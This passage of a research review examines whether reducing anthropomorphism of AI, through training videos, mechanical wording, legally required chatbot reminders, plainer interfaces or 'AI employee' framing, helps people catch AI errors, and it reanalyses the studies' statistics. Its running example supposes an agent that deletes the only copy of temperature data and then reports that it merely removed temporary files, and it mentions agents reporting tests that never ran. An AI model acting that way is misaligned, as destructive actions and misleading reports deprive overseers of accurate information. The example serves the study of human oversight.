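But noticing a contradiction did not help people identify wrong answers in this experiment, because contradictory responses were right exactly as often as they were wrong. Out of 100 contradictory responses, 50 right and 50 wrong, the machine group would reject about 43 and the other groups about 36. If the seven extra rejections were split evenly between right and wrong answers, the machine group would correctly reject three or four more wrong answers and mistakenly reject three or four more right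 ones.

More generally, when there are two possible answers and the AI is right half the time, a person's accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (agreement when the AI is right − agreement when it is wrong)

Relying less on right and wrong answers alike lowers both terms in the brackets and leaves accuracy where it was.

The paper's appendix reports that participants answered correctly 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. Since there were only two options, they agreed with about 67% of Theta's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 46%. Tossing a coin or always agreeing with Theta would have given 50%. Their signal detection sensitivity, d′, was about −0.24, meaning they were slightly more likely to reject right answers than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants held mistaken beliefs about the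 subjects, which is plausible because many of the correct answers are surprising. For example, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than have walked on the moon.

People were about as accurate with contradictory responses (44.9%) as with coherent ones (45.1%), even though they agreed with the contradictory ones 23 percentage points less often. There is therefore little reason to expect that the machine group's larger drop in agreement, of about 30 points, made it more accurate. The machine group may still have rejected mainly wrong answers, but the agreement figures alone cannot show this, and Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each video.

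The result could still matter in practice. Participants asked more follow-up questions about contradictory responses and spent longer on them. A reviewer who does this at work can check with a colleague or look at a log or backup. Contradictions in an agent's report may also be better evidence of error than they were in the experiment. If eight in ten contradictory reports described faulty work, seven extra rejections would catch five or six faults and cause one or two false alarms.

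A wrong report can still be coherent. For example, an agent that has deleted the only copy of a month's temperature readings might report, without contradicting itself, that it removed temporary files and freed disk space. The machine group agreed with coherent responses at least as often as the other groups did, and half of those responses were wrong.

The machine video also probably did not work by making people anthropomorphise less, since it had not lowered their ratings of the models' mental capacities. A simpler explanation is that it taught viewers something about how models produce text. The narrator explained that a model chooses among several likely words and can therefore give different responses to the same input. Viewers who had just learned this had a reason to be suspicious when a response changed direction halfway through, whether or not they thought models had minds.

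### Mechanical wording and human wording

Freire and colleagues give a linguistic reason for the usual advice to replace verbs such as "understands" with mechanical ones. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers may take a speaker to be someone who means what they say. The researchers think that such grammar could strengthen anthropomorphism but may not cause it.

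The three videos partly test the effect of wording, because their scripts describe training in nearly identical sentences with different verbs. Large quantities of data allow a model to "predict sequences of words" in the machine video, "learn patterns" in the tool video, and "understand the world and people" in the companion video. The results suggest that strongly human wording can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to AI than they otherwise would, while mechanical wording does not lead them to attribute fewer. An organisation that already describes its software in ordinary terms might therefore gain little by removing the remaining mental verbs, whereas one that markets its software as a caring friend could have a real effect on what people believe about it.

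However, the videos can't isolate the effect of the verbs, because the companion video also had the robot figure and explicit claims about empathy and compassion. These could have raised the ratings even if the verbs had been the same.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people attributed more human-like minds and traits to technology after researchers merely described it as if it were a person. But a change in what people attribute to an AI is only the first step towards a change in how many of its errors they catch. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 ethically oriented studies and found little empirical work connecting the effects of human-like interaction to specific guidance for designers or regulators, which would include rules about what verbs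 to use.

A further difficulty is that mechanical wording often brings extra information with it. Here are three descriptions of the deleted temperature readings:

1. The agent thought that "temp_series" was a scrap directory.
2. The system classified "temp_series" as a scrap directory.
3. The delete command matched every directory whose name began with "temp".

The second description sounds more technical than the first but gives a reviewer no more information. The third identifies the fault, which helps the reviewer find other directories at risk. If reviewers did better with the third description than with the first, the extra information would be the most likely reason, but researchers who compared only those two would attribute the improvement to the wording. To test the wording, they would have to compare the first description with the second.

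The difference matters when writing a style guide for agent logs, because a rule that bans "thought" can produce either of the other two descriptions. The second, which uses "classified", is easier to write but may be slightly worse than the first, because it suggests that the system ran a definite check on the directory when it may not have.

### Short lessons as AI-literacy training

AI-literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, how to use them or where they fail. The machine video is a small example of teaching how they work. It covers prediction, attention, how the next word is chosen and the need for large amounts of data. In the first experiment, its viewers answered four comprehension questions, such as how a model usually selects the next word. The tool video teaches people how to use AI, advising them to be specific, to ask again if the output disappoints and to refine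 a draft over several messages.

People who watched the tool video were more confident than people who watched no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70), and they reported more trust in the output than the companion group did. But they relied on Theta about as much as everyone else, and no more selectively when its responses were contradictory. This should worry anyone who plans to train supervisors this way. A course with the same results would probably get good feedback, because participants would leave feeling capable, but there is no evidence in these figures that they would be better at finding mistakes.

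Knowledge of next-word prediction is more useful to a reviewer because it explains why a fluent answer can be false and why the same request can produce different results. But a reviewer can't learn from it that a particular agent deletes directories without checking for backups, or that it tends to report that a test passed when it never ran. To learn those things, people need examples of that agent's failures or some experience of checking its work. Cognitive ratings fell after people used Theta, which suggests that experience can change beliefs quickly, though the participants never found out which of its answers were wrong.

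The two experiments also don't show whether training would have a lasting effect or work on experienced users. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a single lesson within the same session, so nobody knows whether the machine group would have been as careful a week later. They also recruited people with little experience, and the second experiment excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, which would rule out most people who supervise agents for a living. Regular users have already seen models contradict themselves, so a lesson that explains why this happens might change their behaviour less. It might also change it more, if it helped them make sense of failures that had puzzled them, and the data don't show which is more likely.

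### Laws that require reminders

While researchers were testing videos, legislators in several US states began to require a much shorter message. They want to prevent unhealthy attachment to companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support.

The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The operator need not give the opening notice more than once a day.

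California's law, SB 243, is more selective. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an operator must give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human. For users the operator knows are minors, the law also requires a notice at least every three hours, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

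By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Some require this only at the outset and others repeatedly. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

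These laws will rarely affect people who oversee agents at work, because all of them, except Hawaii's, exempt chatbots used for business purposes. They are relevant here because they are based on the idea that telling people often enough that a machine is a machine will make them treat it as one.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it like a human and to have the emotions and reactions they would have with one. A reminder, he said, "interrupts that process". On this view, the reminder only has to bring to mind, at the right moment, what the user already knows.

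### The case against reminders

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders to users that they are talking to a chatbot may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument.

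Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become strongly attached to it anyway. Namvarpour and Chang (2026) report in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that teenagers who knew the AI was artificial still felt guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that a reminder could deepen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip about them, and confiding in a companion tends to make people feel closer to it. Repeatedly telling users "this is not a human" may therefore emphasise what attracts them to the chatbot.

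The researchers worry most that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are also saddened by knowing it isn't a person. A reminder could make someone who is already isolated lonelier, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense, and they do not reject reminders altogether. They want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026).

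Their article is an opinion paper and does not report a trial. There is good evidence that users know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't fully answer Bores, who already assumes they know. A person can know this and still not have it in mind at two in the morning, three hours into a conversation. Studies of what users believe cannot show whether a reminder helps at that point.

An experiment could isolate the effect of telling people that an AI is a machine by comparing a reminder with an equally long interruption that doesn't mention humans or machines. This comparison is necessary for a notice like California's, which combines the statement that the chatbot is not human with a suggestion to take a break. If the notice reduced attachment, the break might account for the whole effect.

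Some legislators have gone beyond reminders. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a New York law, signed in October 2026, that restricts twelve kinds of features for users under 18, including simulated emotions and flattery. Such a law changes how the chatbot behaves without trying to change what users believe about it.

Only some of the arguments against reminders apply to the oversight of agents. Those about attachment and distress matter little here, because a supervisor who checks file operations is unlikely to confide in the agent or to feel lonely on learning what it is. The argument that people already know they are dealing with a machine applies well. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, even people who hadn't watched the companion video rated language models at only 2.15 out of 7 for human-likeness, where 2 meant "slightly human-like".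 Such people would already believe a notice that the agent isn't human, much as Nass and Moon's account would predict.

Bores's reply could also apply to supervisors. Someone who has approved forty sensible commands in a row may have started treating the agent as a reliable colleague, and an interruption might break that habit. But the interruption would help only if the supervisor looked more closely at the next command, and the words "this is not a human" don't indicate what to look for. A notice such as "this command deletes files that have no backup" would interrupt the supervisor just as well and also identify the problem.

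### The bare instruction

Neither of Chen and colleagues' experiments tested the simplest form of the advice, which is to tell people not to anthropomorphise the agent. Their participants watched lessons and answered trivia questions with a chatbot's help, but had no agent to supervise. The laws on reminders deal with attachment to AI companions. None of this evidence shows whether people who supervise agents catch more errors after being told not to anthropomorphise them.

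The instruction may have less effect than the machine video because it only discourages one way of explaining a model's output, whereas the video offered viewers an alternative. The wording is also ambiguous. One supervisor might take it as a request to stop writing "the agent thought" in reports, another as a warning that the agent is incompetent, and a third as a point about machine consciousness. Only taking it as a warning would clearly affect how supervisors check the agent's work, and that could lead to more false alarms as easily as to more errors caught.

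Researchers could test the instruction directly by giving every participant the same agent log with ten planted errors, some exposed by contradictions and others hidden in coherent reports. One group would be told not to anthropomorphise the agent. A second would read an equally long notice on an unrelated subject, to show whether any message at all makes people read more carefully, and a third would read a notice about where this agent tends to fail. The researchers would then count both the errors and the sound actions that each participant flagged, because the machine group's results show how easily greater caution can be mistaken for better judgement.

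The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find five of the ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one error, the researchers would need about 63 people in each group, or about 250 to detect an improvement of half an error. Planning for the smaller effect would be sensible, since none of the three videos measurably changed overall reliance.

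## Experiments that change how human the interface seems

A company that deploys an AI agent can change the agent's manner instead of telling users how to think about it, for example by removing its name, its cheerful tone or the word "I". This could work better than a notice if people form a quick first impression of a machine and correct it only with effort, because it changes what they base the impression on.

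Designers add some human-like cues, such as names, voices and typing indicators. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that others appear because language models learn from text that people wrote. They argue that both kinds can lead users to rely on a system too much, but their paper catalogues risks and does not report an experiment.

Researchers have measured several outcomes in experiments. From least to most closely related to oversight, they are how much people say they trust the system, whether they accept its advice, whether they choose to check that advice, and whether they catch the system's errors.

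### Perceived humanness and rated trust

The broadest experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), covers six countries. To choose which humanlike cues to vary, the researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and explain what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it.

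The researchers then recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and told them all that they were talking to a language model. They varied the chatbot's design and its manner. The more human design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The more sociable manner added warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each participant talked to a chatbot with the more human design, the more sociable manner, both or neither.

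The version with both features raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale, compared with the plainest version. Each feature alone raised them by about 0.2. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not reliably change.

Trust did not change overall either. In a game with real rewards, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They entrusted almost exactly as much to the most human version as to the least human one, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants wrote more to the more human chatbot, perhaps partly because it wrote more to them.

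Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because people's view of the chatbot's competence did not change. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly took more of its advice. But Schimmelpfennig's participants chatted about everyday matters such as food, so they had no work to check. Entrusting points to a chatbot is also quite different from accepting its claim that a directory contains only scrap files.

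The effects differed between countries, which the overall result doesn't show. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the more human versions and were more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who used the more human design without the sociable manner showed the opposite pattern on all three measures.

These differences are a reason to test a design where people will use it, but they don't yet show what people in each country prefer. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and each version had only about 100 participants per country. They compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance alone. Only Brazilian, German and American participants reliably rated the version with both features as more humanlike, so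 the Japanese response may have had little to do with the chatbot seeming human.

Reani, He and Bao (2026) separated the cues further in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. In their experiment, 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser's name was either "David" or a bot code, and its picture was either a photograph of a person or an image of a computer. Its style was either procedural or friendly, with small talk and human-like pauses.

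The friendly tone had the largest effect, raising perceived humanness by 0.29 points on a 7-point scale. The photograph raised it by 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. An adviser with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than one with none. None of the cues reliably changed how much participants trusted the adviser.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk through trust. They base this on how human each participant found the adviser, regardless of which version the participant saw. Participants who found it more human trusted its competence more (a correlation of 0.39), and those who trusted its competence more thought its recommendation less risky to follow.

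The link between perceived humanness and perceived risk varied with financial knowledge. Among people who said they knew little about finance, each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.093 points less perceived risk through confidence in the adviser's competence. Among those who said they knew a lot, the reduction was 0.060 points. But in this group, each extra point of humanness also went with 0.161 points more perceived risk, which outweighed the reduction. A friendly adviser might therefore reassure novices but make more knowledgeable people warier.

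However, the researchers randomised only the cues, not how human people found the adviser. Someone who likes chatbots may rate one as both more human and more competent for that reason alone, and removing a photograph wouldn't change that. The cues may also have affected trust, but too weakly for the experiment to detect. If the whole correlation between humanness and confidence in competence were causal, giving the adviser all three human cues would raise that confidence by only about 0.12 points on a 7-point scale. With about 157 people per version, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

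In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) found that people saw more of a mind in ChatGPT but trusted it less when they used it for human-like tasks rather than computer-like ones. She varied the task, not the chatbot's manner, but she also found that people want less warmth and empathy from a chatbot when the task is computer-like. Most of an agent's work with files and code would probably count as computer-like, so its users may not miss a friendly tone.

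### Trust after errors

People who oversee an agent sometimes see it fail, so it matters how their trust responds. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues reported three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent while the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more human-like, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the agents also behaved like people trying to repair trust.

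Resilient trust is useful after a rare mistake by a reliable system, but harmful when the system has become worse, as it had in these experiments. In the earlier example, a reviewer whose trust hardly changed after the agent deleted the temperature readings would probably not check the next deletion more carefully.

A later replication gives the idea little support. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was always right at first, then right 67.5%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. Trust fell differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. A sample of 60 could miss a modest effect, although the comparison is more sensitive because every participant judged all four agents.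 The original finding is a good reason to test agents over a series of errors, but designers shouldn't assume it will hold for theirs.

### Accepting advice

Whether people change a decision matters more than what they say about trust. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured such changes in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

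In the first experiment, 135 people worked with either a life-size humanoid robot in the room or a similar robot projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no difference. When the robot disagreed, people reversed 58% of their identifications.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three virtual robots. The first had a human-like body, face and gestures, and spoke to participants about their choices. The second spoke the same words but looked like a machine with a camera. The third looked like the second but gave its verdicts only in a text box.

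| Robot | Rated humanness (out of 5) | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like and talking | 2.61 | 67.9% |
| Machine-like and talking | 2.54 | 68.9% |
| Machine-like with a text box | 2.30 | 65.1% |

Holbrook and colleagues report a modest effect of human-likeness, which seems to come from conversation rather than a human body. The true effect may be even smaller. Each participant faced about six disagreements, so the 2.8-point gap between the human-like robot and the text box is within what chance could produce (about 4.5 points in either direction). The researchers' statistical test was significant, but it compared responses to disagreement with responses to agreement, so it also depended on the few times people changed their answer after the robot agreed.

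The robots' random advice did far more harm than any human-like feature, even though the robots had introduced themselves as fallible. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 41%. Replacing the humanoid with a text box would have reduced reversals only from about 68 to 65 in every hundred disagreements.

People reversed more decisions when they thought the robot was intelligent, and they rated the humanoid and the text-box machine as about equally intelligent (4.00 and 3.97 out of 5). As in the six-country experiment, the design made the system seem more human without making it seem more capable. Participants also could not look at the evidence again, so the experiment shows how people defer when they are unsure, but not whether a human-like manner would stop them checking.

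### Choosing to verify

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could check the answers by questioning the chatbot, searching the web or using other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

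Participants rated the warm chatbot at 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one at 4.78. The researchers did not ask how human either seemed. Warmth had no reliable effect on whether people opened other pages or asked the chatbot follow-up questions. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less.

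Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though not quite significant (p = .057). The warm tone probably made people more willing to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A neutral tone would therefore probably lead people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

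Participants who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot also didn't always choose the right one, since each question had four options. When the chatbot was wrong, participants were not reliably less accurate with the warm version than with the neutral one. Those who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate overall, although those who consulted other AI tools tended to be.

Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually trusting or unusually interested in the task, so the proportions who checked may not apply to people at work.

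### Why removing all human-like language could backfire

A reviewer would lose nothing if an agent's reports dropped "Amazing question!", but many proposals go much further. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) collected suggestions such as removing "I", avoiding verbs like "think" and "know", and stating that the system is not human. Of the 11 papers they found that proposed such edits, only 5 tested whether the edits reduce anthropomorphism.

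They also asked 350 people in the United States to mark what seemed human-like in chatbot responses and rewrite it. At least one reader found human-like behaviour in about 80% of the examples. Readers picked out greetings and claims to have feelings, but also long answers that seemed to consider many aspects of a question. Some thought that expressions of certainty or doubt, from "maybe" to "Confidence: 100%", suggested that the system could consider whether it was right.

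A rule against everything that seems human would therefore remove some of the words that help a reviewer decide what to check. Suppose the agent in the deletion example had reported, "I'm not sure whether temp_series has a backup." A strict style guide would cut this sentence because it has a first-person pronoun and refers to a mental state, but it might be the most useful sentence in the report.

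An experiment published in 2024 suggests that it helps when an AI expresses doubt. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw answers with no expression of doubt. For a second group, half of the answers began with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third group, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

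People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 74.8% of the time when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. People who saw no AI answers gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. First-person doubt also made participants more accurate, which an exploratory analysis attributed to less agreement with wrong answers. It therefore reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI expressed doubt impersonally, agreement was 77.6%, which was not reliably different from when it never expressed doubt.

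This is good evidence for keeping expressions of doubt, but weak evidence that the word "I" matters. The two groups that saw doubt differed by less than three percentage points. In the group that saw impersonal doubt, agreement was about 14 points lower for answers that expressed doubt than for answers that didn't. In the group that saw first-person doubt, it was only about 6 points lower. An agent that reports "No backup found for temp_series" might therefore warn a reviewer just as well as one that says it isn't sure, and it would satisfy the style guide.

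The researchers assigned doubt without regard to whether an answer was right. If an agent expressed doubt mainly where it was likely to be wrong, it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as make them more cautious. Current models can't be relied on to do this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words that signal certainty. In another experiment, whose results are preliminary, expressions of uncertainty led people to check citations more often. They then adopted fewer answers whose citations didn't support them, while adopting well-supported answers about as often as before.

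*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes between kinds of human-like language. Empathy and social pleasantries can lead users to overestimate a system's competence, while accurate expressions of uncertainty could help them decide when to rely on it. A style guide for agents should probably treat the two differently, even though readers may find both human-like.

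### How few experiments reach error detection

| Experiment | Rated trust | Accepting advice | Choosing to verify | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | No overall change | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reani and colleagues | No reliable change from the cues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Not compared here | Slightly more reversals | Not possible | Not tested |
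| Yazan and colleagues | Measured only as a prior attitude | More agreement with wrong answers | No reliable change | Tested one answer at a time |

Only Yazan and colleagues come close to covering the last column. Their participants judged whether a single answer was right, which is a simple form of error detection. But someone auditing an agent has to find an unknown number of errors in a long record, where most lines are fine and nobody has pointed out which ones to judge.

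*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing what a computer-using agent had done. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The experiment changed how the interface presented the agent's work, not how human the agent seemed. Its results still suggest that tests of an agent's manner should measure accuracy, because this interface would have looked like a success if the experiment had measured only speed and confidence.

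In *When Anthropomorphic Realism Backfires*, Kim, D'Arcy and Straub (2026) plan an experiment to test whether people hand over their login credentials to an IT-support agent. They will vary how quickly the agent responds and how much authority and urgency its requests convey. They predict most disclosures when people feel sure what kind of agent they are dealing with but the legitimacy of the request is doubtful. If they are right, becoming sure that an agent is a machine could make users less careful about its requests. They have not yet reported results.

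### Changing the interface or instructing the user

Changing an interface and instructing its users can both make an AI seem more human, but so far there is much less evidence that either can make it seem less human than it normally does. Chen and colleagues' machine video barely did so, and the interface experiments mostly compared a plain system with one that had extra human cues. Even Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot, which used no emojis or emotional language, scored above the middle of the warmth scale, and nobody tested a plainer version.

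An interface change reaches people who would skip a training video, and they don't have to remember a lesson because the change is present every time they read the agent's output. This should matter most to supervisors who approve commands quickly. Yazan and colleagues' result suggests that tone can affect what people accept even when few of them mention it. Only 7 of their 199 participants brought up the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it.

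But users learn nothing about the system from a plainer tone, whereas Chen and colleagues' machine video gave viewers a reason to be wary of responses that contradicted themselves. Removing a name or an emoji gives a reviewer no comparable reason to suspect one output more than another. At most, it is likely to make the reviewer more cautious about all of them.

Instruction is not automatically better either, because its effect depends on what it covers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining how language models work had no significant effect on people's trust in the models or on their confidence in their decisions about relying on them. Messages about risk reduced people's comfort with relying on a model for medical questions by about 0.29 standard deviations. Comfort was self-reported, so this drop does not necessarily mean that people would find more mistakes.

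The two approaches can also work together. An agent's report can include a clear statement that the agent found no backup, and training can teach supervisors to stop a deletion when they see that statement. Removing the agent's name would not give supervisors this information or teach them how to respond to it.

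## An experiment on managers reviewing work from an "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, came closer than the interface experiments to testing how people audit an agent's work. They asked 813 managers to find errors in a set of documents and varied whether the drafter was described as an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. On average, describing the AI as an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome, including how well managers found errors. The drop in error detection that made the study well known appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

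### Five flawed documents

The researchers, from Boston University and a research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check.

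Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were identical in all three groups, but the introductions differed. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the budgets with an AI tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The human employee group read much the same about a person called Alex, a recent hire from a similar job at another company.

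Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. They then asked whether the managers wanted someone else to review the documents too. Nearly everyone said yes when this was free, so the researchers asked again with a reward at stake. Managers who requested a review gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

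### The average and the subgroup

| Outcome | AI tool, all managers | Change with "AI employee" | AI tool, firms with agents on the chart | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Requested a review despite the stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59 of 100 | −1 | 51 of 100 | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14 of 100 | +3 | 19 of 100 | +8 |

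The experiment was large enough to estimate the average effect on F1 fairly precisely. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the label probably didn't lower managers' average F1 by more than about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The estimate for review requests is less precise, and is consistent with anything from a decrease of 6 points to an increase of 11. The small rise in accountability assigned to the AI came closest to statistical significance (p = .07).

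Some managers missed the description or did not believe it. When the researchers asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89% of the AI employee group. This would weaken any effect of the label, but the average change in F1 is so close to zero that correcting for this would make little difference.

The label did change one attitude across the whole sample. About 58% of the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, compared with about 69% of the AI employee group. As with Chen and colleagues' videos, a description could change what people said about AI without measurably changing how they handled its output.

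Among managers whose firms list agents on a chart, F1 fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, a relative drop of 16%. Recall fell by about 7 points and precision by about 8, although the drop in precision is less certain. Because both fell, these managers were probably worse at telling errors from sound text, not just less willing to object.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If managers from these firms made up 23% of each group, each group had about 60 of them, about 55 of whom had an F1 score. The drop in error detection therefore comes from comparing roughly 110 people in total.

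The graphs show 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. The 95% interval for the drop in F1, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from almost nothing to about 13 points. The increase in review requests is better established, with an interval of roughly 8 to 36 points.

The experiment had so few participants that it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in F1 only if the true drop was about 9 points or more. Statistically significant results from small comparisons tend to exaggerate the true effect, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. So the true drop may be less than 7 points, even if the label does impair review in these firms.

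Wiles and colleagues randomised the label but could not randomise which firms put agents on their organisation charts. Managers at these firms were more likely than other managers to work for companies with over 10,000 employees (31% against 17%), to hold a lower managerial rank (43% against 30%) and to use AI at least weekly (85% against 77%). Any of these differences might explain why the label affected these managers and not others.

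The researchers argue that the label matters only where it is credible. A manager whose firm has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as a fiction, while one who already works alongside such agents may respond as usual. To test other explanations, they split the sample by daily AI use, technology industry and firm size, but no split reproduced the full pattern. They did not test managerial rank this way. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require changing an agent's formal status at some firms and not at others.

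The case for the subgroup result also depends on whether the researchers had planned to look for it. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, escalation, confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes. It is dated 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. Its public fields mention neither organisation charts nor accountability, and the full analysis plan is not public. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper, notes that this subgroup was not the main one the researchers had pre-registered.

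The paper reports four ways of dividing the managers. With a standard correction for four comparisons, a difference between the subgroup and everyone else is significant only if its p-value is below .0125. The difference in review requests meets that threshold (p = .004), but the difference in F1 does not (p = .03), and the differences in accountability are not significant even at .05. This correction is too strict if the researchers planned from the start to focus on organisation charts and added the other divisions only as checks. The analysis plan would show whether they did. Without it, the increase in review requests is fairly convincing, but the drop in error detection still needs a replication.

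### How the result became a headline

Much of the coverage left out both the average and the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the same figure for people in general. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports a 16% drop for managers in general.

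The two percentages may come from different versions of the analysis, because Heil's 17% comes from the later one. They also depend on the measure. The 16% in the March draft refers to F1, while the share of errors caught fell from 37% to about 30% in the subgroup, a relative drop of about 19%.

Leaving out the subgroup is a much bigger problem than the choice between 16% and 18%. Across all managers, the tool group caught 41% of the errors, so an 18% drop would be about 7 percentage points. The estimated average drop was 0.3 points, and the 95% interval excludes drops of more than about 4 points, so the headline figure is inconsistent with the experiment's results for managers in general.

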